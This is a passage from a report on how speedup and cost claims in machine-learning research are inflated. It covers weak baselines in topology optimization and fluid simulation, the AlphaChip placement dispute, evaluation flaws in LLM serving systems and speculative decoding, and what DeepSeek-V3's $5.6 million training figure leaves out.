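HGTO was still 4.9 and 10.8 times as fast as its creators' classical code on the two largest grids. It fell behind only when the classical code used a better equation solver, which made that code 20 times as fast on the largest grid. VoroTO's creators had never run the classical program at full scale and had estimated its running time from smaller runs.

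The phase-field result is small but reliable. The network predicts some steps of a classical optimizer that already used a fast solver, so an auditor could have done little to speed up the baseline.

The one-shot generator's huge speedup also held, but only against the classical code its creators had chosen. That code needed more than 4,600 structural analyses for a problem with fewer than 10,000 unknowns, whereas the classical runs for OAT took at most 150 rounds. Yang and Wang kept each paper's classical algorithm and changed only how it ran, so they can't tell whether a better algorithm would close the gap. The generator, which they had to retrain, made designs that bent almost twice as much under load as the finished classical ones, so the speedup is for reaching that lower quality.

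For the remaining two methods, the material that researchers had released did not allow a fair comparison.

### An audit whose judges disagreed

To find out how often published comparisons have these faults, Yang and Wang also examined 57 articles from a random sample. Of these, 28 claimed speedups, with a median of 24.5x and a maximum of 300,000x. Yang and Wang used two Claude models to assess each article and another to resolve disagreements. The models classified 8 of the 28 claims as comparing designs of unequal quality, and Yang and Wang counted 11 when they reviewed the verdicts themselves.

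Other judges differed more, with GPT-6-Sol finding unequal quality in 21 of 32 speed claims and GPT-6-Luna in 14 of 38. The totals differ because the models classified different articles as making speed claims. The share with unequal quality therefore ranges from 29% to 66%. The two original Claude readers agreed on this question for only 55% of the articles that both included. The audit is good evidence that the fault exists in this field, but its estimate of how common the fault is is unreliable.

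None of the 28 claims failed the test for an efficient baseline, but this is weak evidence that the baselines were efficient. The judges passed a baseline unless they had evidence that it was slow, and in 15 cases the article gave too little information to tell. Only one article named its equation solver. Slow classical code accounted for much of the speedup lost in the re-runs, and readers of the articles usually couldn't have detected it.

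### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow and related physics. They found 82 articles that compared such a network's speed with a classical solver's. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed that their network was better, and 60 of these 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

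McGreivy and Hakim called a baseline weak if it broke either of two rules. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal run time, and the classical method had to be efficient for that equation. When they were unsure, they passed the article. Their table shows that 25 of the 60 articles with weak baselines used an inefficient classical method, so the other 35 failed only because the accuracy didn't match.

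Researchers can easily make the mistake of comparing a neural network and a classical solver at different levels of accuracy. They usually train the network on answers from a very accurate classical solver and then time the network against that same solver. But a classical solver can also run faster, with less accuracy, on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that this kind of comparison could make a solver appear orders of magnitude faster than itself, if its coarse-grid version were timed against its fine-grid version.

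In a re-run of ten results against stronger baselines, the classical program was faster than the network in seven. The best-known of the ten is the Fourier neural operator, whose developers reported a speedup of up to 1,000x over a solver on a 256 × 256 grid. A more suitable solver matched the network's accuracy on a 7 × 7 grid. The network was still 7x faster than that solver, but it ran on a GPU and the solver ran on a laptop's CPU. Another network, for simulating turbulent flow, went from 80x faster to slightly slower. Its developers had found the same when they tested a stronger baseline.

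McGreivy and Hakim chose mostly highly cited articles on simple problems to re-run, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the field. They also emailed every article's authors. Fifteen replied, and their replies covered 23 articles. Seven agreed with the verdicts, six disagreed and two added information. McGreivy and Hakim changed seven table entries as a result. The 79% still depends on two people's judgment, but they gave the people they criticized a chance to correct it.

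### Missing negative results

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers leave out unfavorable results. Of 232 abstracts that reported results, 220 reported only good news, 12 reported both good and bad, and none reported only bad.

They then compared two groups of articles. Of the 76 that claimed to beat classical solvers, 80% mentioned speed or cost in the abstract. The second group was 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which can take hours or days to solve an equation that a classical program solves in minutes or less. Only 8% of these compared speeds in the abstract, and 12% did so anywhere in the article.

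The contrast between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because an article could enter the first group only if it compared speeds, so that group was bound to mention speed more often. The second group's 12% is stronger evidence by itself. Its researchers had all run a classical solver to check their network's accuracy, so they must have seen that the solver was faster, yet 53 of the 60 articles don't mention this. McGreivy and Hakim describe their findings as evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

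### When training time should count

Someone who downloads a finished network doesn't pay for its training, so the time per answer is the right measure. A team that has to generate examples and train its own network should count both costs, and ask how many answers it needs before the network saves time overall. McGreivy and Hakim give an equation for this break-even number, *N*, which rearranges to:

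*N* = (time to generate data + time to train) ÷ (*t* − *t* ÷ *s*)

Here *t* is the classical program's time per answer at matched accuracy, and *s* is the network's speedup. The denominator is the time saved per answer. If it is zero or negative, the network never saves time overall.

Suppose preparing the data and training a network take 100 hours, and the classical program takes 10 seconds per answer. A network with a 10x speedup saves 9 seconds per answer and makes up the 100 hours after 40,000 answers. With a 1,000x speedup, it saves 9.99 seconds and breaks even after about 36,000 answers, so a hundredfold increase in the speedup makes little difference. The baseline has a much larger effect. If better classical code takes 1 second per answer, the faster network needs about 364,000 answers to break even.

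OAT's creators reported using the equivalent of 168 days on one H100 GPU to generate data and 16 days to train, and estimated that OAT would break even after 2.32 million designs. It breaks even after about 1.9 million when compared with 150 rounds of the efficient classical program. At matched quality, the saving on a typical problem falls from about 8 seconds to 1.2, which raises the break-even point to 13.7 million. Yang and Wang prefer an upper limit of 5.3 million, based on the average saving, because OAT saves much more time on problems where the classical program is slow to match its quality. Their figure is better for a mixed workload.

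These numbers are rough because they come from dividing time on one type of GPU by savings on another. A single engineering firm is unlikely to need millions of designs, but all the users of a public model together might. The OAT paper also argues that this accounting ignores the benefit to people who lack the computers to run large optimizations.

### Google's chip placement method

Audits can also make unfair comparisons, by handicapping the new method instead of the baseline. Google says this happened to AlphaChip, which decides where a chip's large components, mostly blocks of memory, should go among up to millions of small logic cells. This task is called macro placement, and a good arrangement needs less wire and lets the chip run faster.

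AlphaChip places a chip's components one at a time and learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The score, called the proxy cost, is a quick estimate that combines wire length with the crowding of components and wires. In *Nature* in 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. They also reported that it beat two classical methods, RePlAce and simulated annealing. RePlAce spreads components out as if they were electric charges. Simulated annealing makes random changes and keeps the improvements, along with a shrinking share of the changes that make the layout worse.

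Markov (2023) argued in *The False Dawn* that AlphaChip was slower than simulated annealing and commercial software, and that its layouts were worse than those produced by either method or by human designers. *Communications of the ACM* published a version of this critique in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Markov had no new measurements and relied on earlier evaluations in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by a team at the University of California, San Diego, and in an unpublished paper from inside Google. Markov also objected that the *Nature* paper had withheld important steps and most of the data needed to repeat the work.

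Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run AlphaChip as published. They objected mainly that the team had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip trains on other chip designs before laying out the target one. In AlphaChip's 2021 results, a version without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version achieved in 6. The objection was serious, but Google had written on its own code page in 2022 that training from scratch gave comparable or better results on one public design.

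The San Diego team of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then repeated the work. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, addressed the objections in turn.

| Google's objection to the 2023 tests | The updated tests |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Google's own pre-trained model, released in 2024 |
| 26 processes collecting experience, not 512 | 256 processes |
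| 8 GPUs, not 16 | Still 8, with Google's batch size |
| Training stopped too early | Up to twice the suggested length |
| Old 45- and 12-nanometer chip technology | 7-nanometer designs added, one of them Google's |

The results for Google's design, a small processor called Ariane, are below. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | Proxy cost | Estimated wire, in meters | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
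| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 0.94 | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 | 11 hours |
| Commercial software from Cadence | 0.946 | 0.75 | about 1 minute |
| RePlAce | 1.219 | 0.95 | about 2 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 | not given |

AlphaChip scored 0.761 in the test by Cheng and colleagues, better than the 0.787 that Google lists for the same design (lower is better), so the test probably didn't put it at a disadvantage. AlphaChip and annealing differed in proxy cost by about as much as runs usually vary, so they are level on that measure, but annealing used 14% less wire.

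The team estimated that its hardware trained AlphaChip about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's, and the team also doubled the training length. Correcting for both reduces AlphaChip's 55 hours to about 11, the same as annealing. But AlphaChip needed eight GPUs and five further servers, while annealing ran on one server, and neither AlphaChip time includes Google's pre-training.

The team also tested three public designs, each in three chip technologies. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, which were all versions of the design with the most cells. AlphaChip also did better than annealing on signal timing in most cases. Cadence's software produced the shortest final wiring in eight of the nine.

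Goldie and colleagues had called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran a 2019 version of Cadence's program on a 7-nanometer Ariane. Its layout used 13% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip's but did worse on timing. The *Nature* paper's annealing baseline was also weaker than it could have been. The San Diego version of annealing allows more kinds of move and regularly copies the best of its 80 parallel attempts over the rest, a technique from 1994.

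The new tests partly support Google on pre-training. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 large components, AlphaChip failed when trained from scratch but succeeded with Google's pre-trained model, though annealing still did slightly better. On the ordinary Ariane, pre-training brought no clear gain in speed. Cheng and colleagues left out a newer option, now recommended by Google, that uses another program to place the small cells, because they were testing the 2021 claim.

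Google's best evidence comes from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 blocks from Google's AI chip, the TPU, without knowing which method had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. In a later dissertation, Goldie reports that AlphaChip has contributed to the last four generations. This is good evidence that the layouts meet the standards of a very expensive product, but outsiders can't check whether other software would have done as well, because the blocks are confidential. Communications of the ACM asked Google for results on public benchmarks in 2024 and did not get them.

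Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego team, helped create RePlAce. According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished Google paper. They also say that a Google committee had rejected that paper because its experiments didn't support its claims. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that AlphaChip's creators have since founded Ricursive, a chip design company valued at $4 billion.

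Markov had also accused the *Nature* paper of misreporting and selective results. *Nature* investigated, and in September 2024 it published an addendum with more detail on the method. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor as finding "little that actually needs correcting". This counts against the accusations of misconduct, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats a strong baseline. On the designs that outsiders can test, it usually doesn't. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 results. OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026) describes circuits that language models improved for its Jalapeño chip, but those came from a different method, so they don't settle whether AlphaChip beats a strong baseline.

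## Surveys of published evaluations: systems that run language models

A serving system runs a trained language model for users. It queues their requests, decides which ones to process together and manages the GPU's memory. Two surveys have examined how researchers test these systems. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, found that the creators of only 3 of 12 influential systems had tested them on varied requests. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, found that papers in one branch of the field used the name "vLLM" for five different baselines. The surveys show that many published gains can't be compared, but finding out how large the gains are requires new measurements. Such measurements suggest that speculative decoding, a popular way to speed up language models, often loses most of its advantage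 when many users share a GPU.

### How a model answers a request

A language model answers in two phases. In the prefill phase, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token. With thousands of tokens to process at once, the GPU's arithmetic units stay busy, so arithmetic usually limits the speed of this phase. In the decode phase, the model produces the other tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. At every step, the GPU has to read all the model's weights and the request's KV cache from memory but does little arithmetic with them, so reading from memory usually limits the speed.

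Serving systems make decoding more efficient by batching, which means processing several requests in the same step so that they share one reading of the weights. Suppose reading the weights takes 20 milliseconds and each request adds 0.3 milliseconds. A single request gets a token every 20.3 milliseconds, or about 49 tokens per second. With 32 requests, a step takes 29.6 milliseconds. The GPU then produces about 1,080 tokens per second, 22 times as many, but each user gets only 34 per second and waits 46% longer for each token.

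Memory limits batch size. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) calculate in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* that a 4,096-token prompt takes up 512 MiB of KV cache in Llama-3.1-8B. On a 24 GB Nvidia L4 GPU, the model's weights leave room for at most 15 such requests.

A system can look good or bad depending on the batch size, the length of the prompts and answers, and whether the tester measures throughput, the wait for the first token or the time between later tokens.

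### Twelve systems and eight criteria

Agrawal and colleagues marked each system's published evaluation as passing or failing against eight criteria, which cover faults in the baselines, the test setup and the metrics. The counts below follow the explanations in their appendix.

| Group | What the evaluation had to do | Passed, of 12 | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Separate the new idea from better engineering | 10 | DistServe: three different codebases, with no test to isolate the idea |
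| Baseline | Tune the baseline and document its settings | 9 | vLLM: a fixed batch size of 8 |
| Setup | Use current types of model | 9 | S-LoRA: a memory-saving feature switched off in the largest model |
| Setup | Test varied workloads | 3 | SpotServe: a single request length |
| Setup | Keep delays short enough for users | 4 | S-LoRA: up to 6 seconds allowed before the first token |
| Metrics | Use a clear and meaningful metric | 10 | MuxServe: "latency" without saying which kind |
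| Metrics | Show the spread of results | 5 | Orca: medians only |
| Metrics | Avoid averages that hide delays | 3 | LoongServe: all delays divided by length |

No system passed all eight. Splitwise did best, with seven passes, and LoongServe did worst, with two.

Most systems passed the baseline criteria, which seems to conflict with the weak baselines that auditors found in other fields. But Agrawal and colleagues required fairly little for a pass. For instance, they passed dLoRA on tuning, though they noted that its paper gave few details. They also passed systems whose headline claims combine the effects of an idea and of engineering, as long as the paper included a test that separates the two.

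The twelve papers are not a random sample, so the counts don't estimate how common these faults are in the field. Several of the assessors also created one of the systems, Sarathi-Serve. They gave it six passes and failed it for allowing pauses of up to 5 seconds between tokens and for not discussing typical pauses.

### How much of NanoFlow's gain came from its idea

*NanoFlow* (2024) reports 1.91 times the throughput of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine, on requests with realistic lengths. The system splits each batch into smaller "nano-batches". While one nano-batch uses the GPU's arithmetic units, another can read from memory or exchange data with other GPUs, so less of the hardware sits idle.

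NanoFlow also compares its system with a version that has the same scheduler and kernels but no nano-batches. Splitting the batch without overlapping the work reduced throughput by 13.2%, because the GPU had to load the weights more often. With overlapping, nano-batches gave a net speedup of 1.17x on requests with long answers and 1.07x on prompts alone. Agrawal and colleagues put the contribution of the core idea at 16% and praise the paper for showing this.

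Dividing 1.91 by 1.17 leaves a factor of about 1.6 for everything else, including a scheduler that prepares the next batch while the GPU works on the current one. The estimate is rough because the two tests used requests of different lengths. Someone choosing between the two engines as they stood in 2024 could reasonably expect the full 1.91x on similar work, but an engineer considering adding nano-batches to another engine should expect something closer to 1.1x or 1.2x.

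The choice of baseline affected the measured speedup even more than the idea did. NanoFlow had 4.18 times the throughput of vLLM on the same requests, but its headline claim is a smaller speedup.

### How an average hides a wait

Many papers report normalized latency, which is the total time for a request divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Agrawal and colleagues give an example of two requests that both wait 10 seconds in a queue and then receive a token every 20 milliseconds. The first answer has 10 tokens and takes 10.2 seconds, or 1.02 seconds per token. The second has 1,000 tokens and takes 30 seconds, or 0.03 seconds per token. The second request's normalized latency is 34 times lower, although both users waited 10 seconds before their answers began.

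They found the same problem in a real test of vLLM summarizing scientific articles. Sixty percent of requests waited more than 25 seconds before processing began, but a graph of normalized latency barely showed the delay.

Averaging only the decode phase can hide pauses in the middle of an answer. Suppose one system delivers 100 tokens at steady intervals of 50 milliseconds. Another delivers 99 tokens at intervals of 20 milliseconds and one after a stall of 3.02 seconds. Both take 5 seconds and average 50 milliseconds per token. The system that stalled even has the lower median interval, at 20 milliseconds against 50. The 99th percentile may also miss a single pause in a hundred intervals, so a tester who cares about stalls has to look at the whole distribution.

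Dividing the delay by the length of the prompt can hide how long users wait. LoongServe's evaluation used prompts of up to 500,000 tokens and reported delays of hundreds of milliseconds per input token. Agrawal and colleagues point out that users would therefore wait thousands or sometimes tens of thousands of seconds for the first token. That is too slow for conversation, even if the system is much faster than its baseline.

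### Five baselines called vLLM

Kliukovkin's survey covers systems that serve many fine-tuned variants of one model, such as a variant for each customer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes these variants cheap by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on, called an adapter. Where the original model multiplies an input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, the variant computes:

*Wx* + *BAx*

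*B* and *A* are thin matrices. Kliukovkin examined 7,051 public adapters and found a median rank of 16. At that rank, if *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, *B* and *A* together have less than 1% as many entries as *W*.

An engine can add *BA* to *W* in advance, so that each token takes no more computation than in the original model, but this requires a full copy of the weights for every adapter. It can instead share *W* across adapters and compute *BAx* separately, which adds some arithmetic but allows requests for different adapters to run in the same batch.

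Kliukovkin recorded the same 25 fields for each of 62 systems, including baselines, numbers of adapters, workloads and available code, and used a language model to help extract the information. A second pass over 52 of the papers changed at least one field in about nine in ten records.

Of the 39 papers that used another serving system as a baseline, 27 used vLLM. The counts below add up to 30 because three papers used two versions.

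| What "vLLM" meant | Papers | Examples of reported throughput gains |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's own support for many adapters | 17 | 1.05x to 1.09x (EpiLoRA), up to 3.02x (LoRazor) |
| Adapters merged into the model's weights | 6 | up to 4x (S-LoRA), up to 57.9x (dLoRA) |
| The original model with no adapters | 3 | up to 12x (Punica) |
| vLLM beside a separate fine-tuning program | 3 | none listed |
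| A program for swapping whole models, built on vLLM | 1 | none listed |

These gains can't be ranked, because a system with a 3x gain over vLLM's own adapter support may well be faster than one with a 50x gain over merged weights. The number of adapters also matters. LoRazor's gain was between 1.04x and 1.12x with four adapters and reached 3.02x only with 128, which were made from four trained ones. The median system used 20 adapters in its main test.

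Omitted work can also favor the baseline, as it did in Punica's 12x result. Punica left out the time that the baselines would have needed to switch between variants, and ran vLLM without the extra arithmetic of any adapter. Including either would have made Punica's advantage larger. The early systems also had no better baseline available, because vLLM did not yet support multiple adapters. It does now, and its source code credits Punica for the kernels involved. When a recent paper reports 1.1x over vLLM, its baseline therefore already includes part of Punica's gain.

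Readers often can't tell which version of vLLM a paper used. Only 11 of the 39 papers that used serving systems as baselines stated a version or commit for any of them, and the versions of vLLM in the survey range from 0.1.3 to 0.30. Peer review doesn't seem to have helped, since 4 of 25 peer-reviewed papers stated a version or commit, compared with 7 of 14 preprints and workshop papers.

Rerunning the comparisons is usually difficult too. Kliukovkin could inspect code or an archived copy for 24 of the 62 systems and found none for 34. The other four either had links that Kliukovkin did not open or only proposed changes to an existing engine. S-LoRA, a baseline in 16 papers, has not changed since January 2024. Kliukovkin also found no public record of language-model requests that identifies the adapter used for each one, so most researchers make up how often each adapter is requested.

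### What reading papers cannot settle

Both surveys give good evidence about what researchers disclosed, but weaker evidence about what they did. vLLM's creators fixed the batch size at 8 and didn't mention it in their paper. Agrawal and colleagues found this fault only by examining the released code, so an assessor who read only the paper might have missed it.

The judgments can also be wrong. Kliukovkin worked alone, and the high rate of corrections in the second pass suggests that the first was unreliable. Ten records never had a second pass, and Kliukovkin did not measure how many errors remained in the others. The count of 11 papers that state a version is a minimum, because Kliukovkin did not read 15 papers to the end of their appendices. Kliukovkin works for Meta and contributes to KServe, a related open-source project, but took no measurements that could favor it. The finding about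 the five baselines is easier to trust than the totals, since anyone can check it against a few papers.

We can't infer from a failed criterion how much a headline claim would shrink. A system tested only on short chats might do just as well on long documents, or it might lose its whole advantage. Kliukovkin ran none of the 62 systems and so could not say how much the five baselines would differ on the same workload.

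### The arithmetic of speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one step. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then adds one itself. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias reported in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) that this made an 11-billion-parameter model 2 to 3 times as fast. They also proved that their rule for accepting tokens leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged, so the method matches the baseline's quality by design.

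The speedup depends on the chance that the large model accepts a drafted token (α), the number of tokens drafted (*k*), and the time the small model takes per token as a share of the large model's (*c*). The first drafted token survives with probability α. The second survives only if the large model accepts both, which has probability α² if the chances are independent, and so on. Counting the token that the large model adds, each round produces on average:

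1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − α) tokens

The round takes *k* × *c* for drafting plus 1 for checking, where 1 is the time of an ordinary decoding step. An ordinary step produces one token, so:

speedup = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ ((1 − α) × (*kc* + 1))

With an acceptance rate of 80% and three drafted tokens, a round produces 2.95 tokens on average. If drafting took no time, the speedup would be 2.95x. Leviathan and colleagues found that their draft models took less than 5% of the large model's time per token, so the speedup in this example would be at least 2.6x.

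Drafting can take far more time than that. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the method in vLLM on Nvidia H100 GPUs. The draft model took about 12.5% of the large model's time when paired with a 70-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the paper estimated 37.5%, even though the draft model had only 0.6 billion parameters. In the example above, these drafting times would reduce the speedup to 2.1x and 1.4x, respectively. The paper did find a much smaller gain on the 8-billion-parameter model, although that model accepted more of the drafted tokens on a set of school math problems (81% versus 75%).

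### Why the gain shrinks in large batches

The formula assumes that the large model can check four tokens in the time it takes to produce one. This is roughly true when memory bandwidth limits speed, because the GPU reads the weights once in either case and has arithmetic capacity to spare. A large batch uses up that spare capacity. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that on an Nvidia A100, the time for the main matrix multiplications in an 8-billion-parameter model grew in proportion to batch size above 256 tokens.

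In the extreme case where arithmetic alone determines the running time, checking four tokens takes four times as long as producing one. The speedup in the example falls from 2.95x to 2.95 ÷ 4, or 0.74x, even if drafting takes no time. The loss comes from checking tokens that the model then rejects. Leviathan and colleagues calculated this extra arithmetic in their original paper and recommended the method for cases where computing capacity is available. But Liu and colleagues note that researchers have often tested speculative decoding with a batch of one, where the assumption holds best.

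The next table compares small and large batches. The first three rows use the school math problems, and the last uses an AI agent that writes code. The third row comes from *Margins, Not Windows* (2026), which presents a rival method. EAGLE and EAGLE-3 replace the separate draft model with a small extra network attached to the large one.

| Source | Method and model | Speedup with a batch of 1 | Speedup with a larger batch |
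|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | EAGLE, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73x | 1.21x at 128 |
| Liu and colleagues | EAGLE-3 with a wide draft tree, Qwen3-8B | 1.85x | below 1x at 64 |
| *Margins, Not Windows* | EAGLE-3, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93x | 1.14x at 16 |
| Wang and colleagues | EAGLE-3, Qwen3-8B | over 2.5x | below 1x above 32 |

A draft tree contains several alternative continuations, so the large model is more likely to accept one. In Liu and colleagues' test with SGLang, a tree of 21 tokens produced 2.92 tokens per round, compared with 2.25 for a single chain of three. But the model accepted fewer than 10% of the tokens in the tree. This waste hardly mattered at a batch size of one, but at 64 the tree was slower than ordinary decoding on every workload, while the chain was still faster.

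Wang and colleagues also promote a rival method, and EAGLE-3 was one of their baselines. The rejection rate in their agent test was high (53%), which may partly explain why they found a slowdown where Liu and colleagues still found a gain. *JS²* (2026) reports that the benefit of speculative decoding shrank as batch size grew and became a loss in every configuration tested, though at larger batch sizes on an A100 than on less powerful GPUs. At high loads, drafting even one token could slow the system down. The paper therefore recommends that serving systems switch speculative decoding off when they are busy.

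The speedup from speculative decoding doesn't always shrink as batch size grows. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that it fell with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, but was greater at large batch sizes for Llama 3.1 8B. According to the paper, memory can also remain the bottleneck in a large batch when texts are very long, because the GPU has to read the KV cache. Batch size is therefore only a rough guide to whether the GPU has spare computing capacity.

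The choice of baseline can change the reported speedup as much as batch size can. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a speedup of almost 5x over ordinary decoding, but only about 1.3x over the strongest existing speculative methods. The smaller figure is the relevant one for an operator who already uses one of those methods.

Speculative decoding may leave some users worse off even at a light load. Agrawal and colleagues sent one request every four seconds to a 70-billion-parameter model running on four H100s. Speculative decoding reduced the median time per token by a factor of 1.3 but increased the 99th percentile by a factor of 1.16. The first token also arrived later, because the draft model also had to process the prompt.

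### vLLM and SGLang with one setting matched

Many requests begin with the same instructions, and an engine can save work by reusing the KV cache for the part they share. vLLM reuses it in blocks of 16 tokens, while SGLang can match a shared beginning of any length. When SGLang is faster, people often attribute it to this difference. Anwar and Keshvadi tested this explanation by running Llama-3.1-8B in each engine on an L4 GPU.

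By default, the engines also handled long prompts differently. vLLM processed each prompt in one step while all other requests waited. SGLang used chunked prefill, which splits the prompt into pieces and lets other requests advance alongside each piece. Both defaults depended on the hardware or the maximum text length, so a tester could easily have missed the difference. Anwar and Keshvadi turned on chunked prefill in vLLM, with the same limit of 2,048 tokens, and kept SGLang's settings unchanged as a control.

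| SGLang's advantage | Default settings | Chunked prefill in both |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token, 8,192-token prompts | 64.1x | 3.94x |
| Median wait for the first token, heavy load | 36.4x | 12.3x |
| 95th-percentile wait for the first token, moderate load | 8.10x | 2.44x |
| Requests completed per second, heavy load | 1.22x | 1.046x |

Matching this one setting removed 78% of the gap in completed requests and 30% to 67% of the gaps in waiting time. Both results use Anwar and Keshvadi's method of calculating such shares from the logarithms of the ratios.

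Under heavy load, a 12.3x difference in waiting time remained although SGLang completed only 4.6% more requests. The reason is that requests arrived slightly faster than vLLM could answer them, so its queue kept growing. If a system falls short of the arrival rate by a share δ and the test lasts *T* seconds, a request that arrives halfway through waits about:

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × *T* ÷ 2

vLLM's shortfall was 4.4% and the test lasted 600 seconds, which gives a wait of about 14 seconds. SGLang's median was about 1 second. A test half as long would have roughly halved vLLM's wait, and one twice as long would have doubled it. The formula overestimated the measured waits by a factor of 1.6 on average, because a slow answer also delayed the follow-up requests that depended on it. But it shows how a 12x headline can come from a 5% difference in capacity and the tester's choice of when to stop.

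At moderate load, vLLM's 95th-percentile wait was still 2.44 times as long as SGLang's, even though both engines kept up with the requests, so a growing queue can't explain the difference. Anwar and Keshvadi suspect that the order of service is responsible, because SGLang first admits the requests with the most text already in its cache, while vLLM takes them in order of arrival. They didn't test this, although running SGLang in order of arrival would be a simple way to do so.

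The caches could still account for some of the difference. If they were the main cause, SGLang's advantage should grow as requests share more text. Instead, SGLang fell from 1.53 times vLLM's speed when prompts shared 30% of their text to 0.81 times when they shared 90%. But Anwar and Keshvadi ran this test only with the default settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the caches.

The study used three runs per condition, one type of GPU and artificial prompts. It tested vLLM 0.6.3 and SGLang 0.4.1, which are old versions, and vLLM now turns on chunked prefill by default where possible. The ratios therefore don't apply to the current engines, but they cast doubt on older papers that used vLLM's defaults as a baseline. If those papers state neither the version nor the settings, readers can't tell whether the same mismatch inflated their results.

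## Cost records: what headline training costs leave out

A reported training cost depends on which expenses it includes, just as a reported speedup depends on the timing boundary. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million. The figure is plausible for the final training run, but it leaves out earlier experiments and staff pay. At three other AI companies, final runs accounted for only about 10% to 23% of spending on computing for research and development. Outsiders' estimates of missing costs can also be far too high, as a well-known estimate of carbon emissions was in 2019.

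### What a training cost can include

The final run produces the weights that a company releases. It starts with pre-training on a huge amount of text, followed by shorter stages that train the model to handle long documents, follow instructions or reason. Before the final run, developers run many smaller experiments to choose the design, data and settings, and some larger runs fail. They also pay for staff and for data, which may include examples written by another AI model.

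Developers can buy chips or rent them by the GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour). Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article, puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at $30,000. At that price, 2,048 of them cost $61 million, while renting the same number for 55 days at $2 per GPU-hour costs $5.4 million. The buyer still has the chips after a training run, so only part of the $61 million should be charged to that run. Rent would equal the purchase price after about 20 months of constant use, before counting electricity.

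### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the cost as follows.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
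| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 for similar work. At those prices, DeepSeek-V3's run would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

Two outside calculations suggest that DeepSeek didn't understate V3's GPU-hours, though some readers suspected it had. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. From this and the reported hours, the research group Epoch AI worked out that DeepSeek's chips ran at about 23% of their maximum speed. That is low enough that the reported hours look high, if anything. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025)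 used general scaling formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure. Its predicted cost of $2.9 million was much further below DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

DeepSeek gave the $5.576 million figure and stated in the same paragraph that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a system to see how much it matters.) DeepSeek also trained V3 on examples from one of its R1 reasoning models, and the figure doesn't include the cost of developing that model.

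### What DeepSeek may have spent in all

Interconnects estimated, based on how AI laboratories usually work, that experiments for V3's pre-training used two to four times as much computing as DeepSeek reported. The writer's team at the research institute Ai2 had trained about 1,000 versions of the model Tülu 3 before settling on a post-training recipe. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, instead tried to estimate all the hardware available to DeepSeek.

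| Estimate | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | V3's final run | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at $2 each |
| $11 million to $22 million | Experiments for V3's pre-training | Interconnects' multiple, priced here at $2 per GPU-hour |
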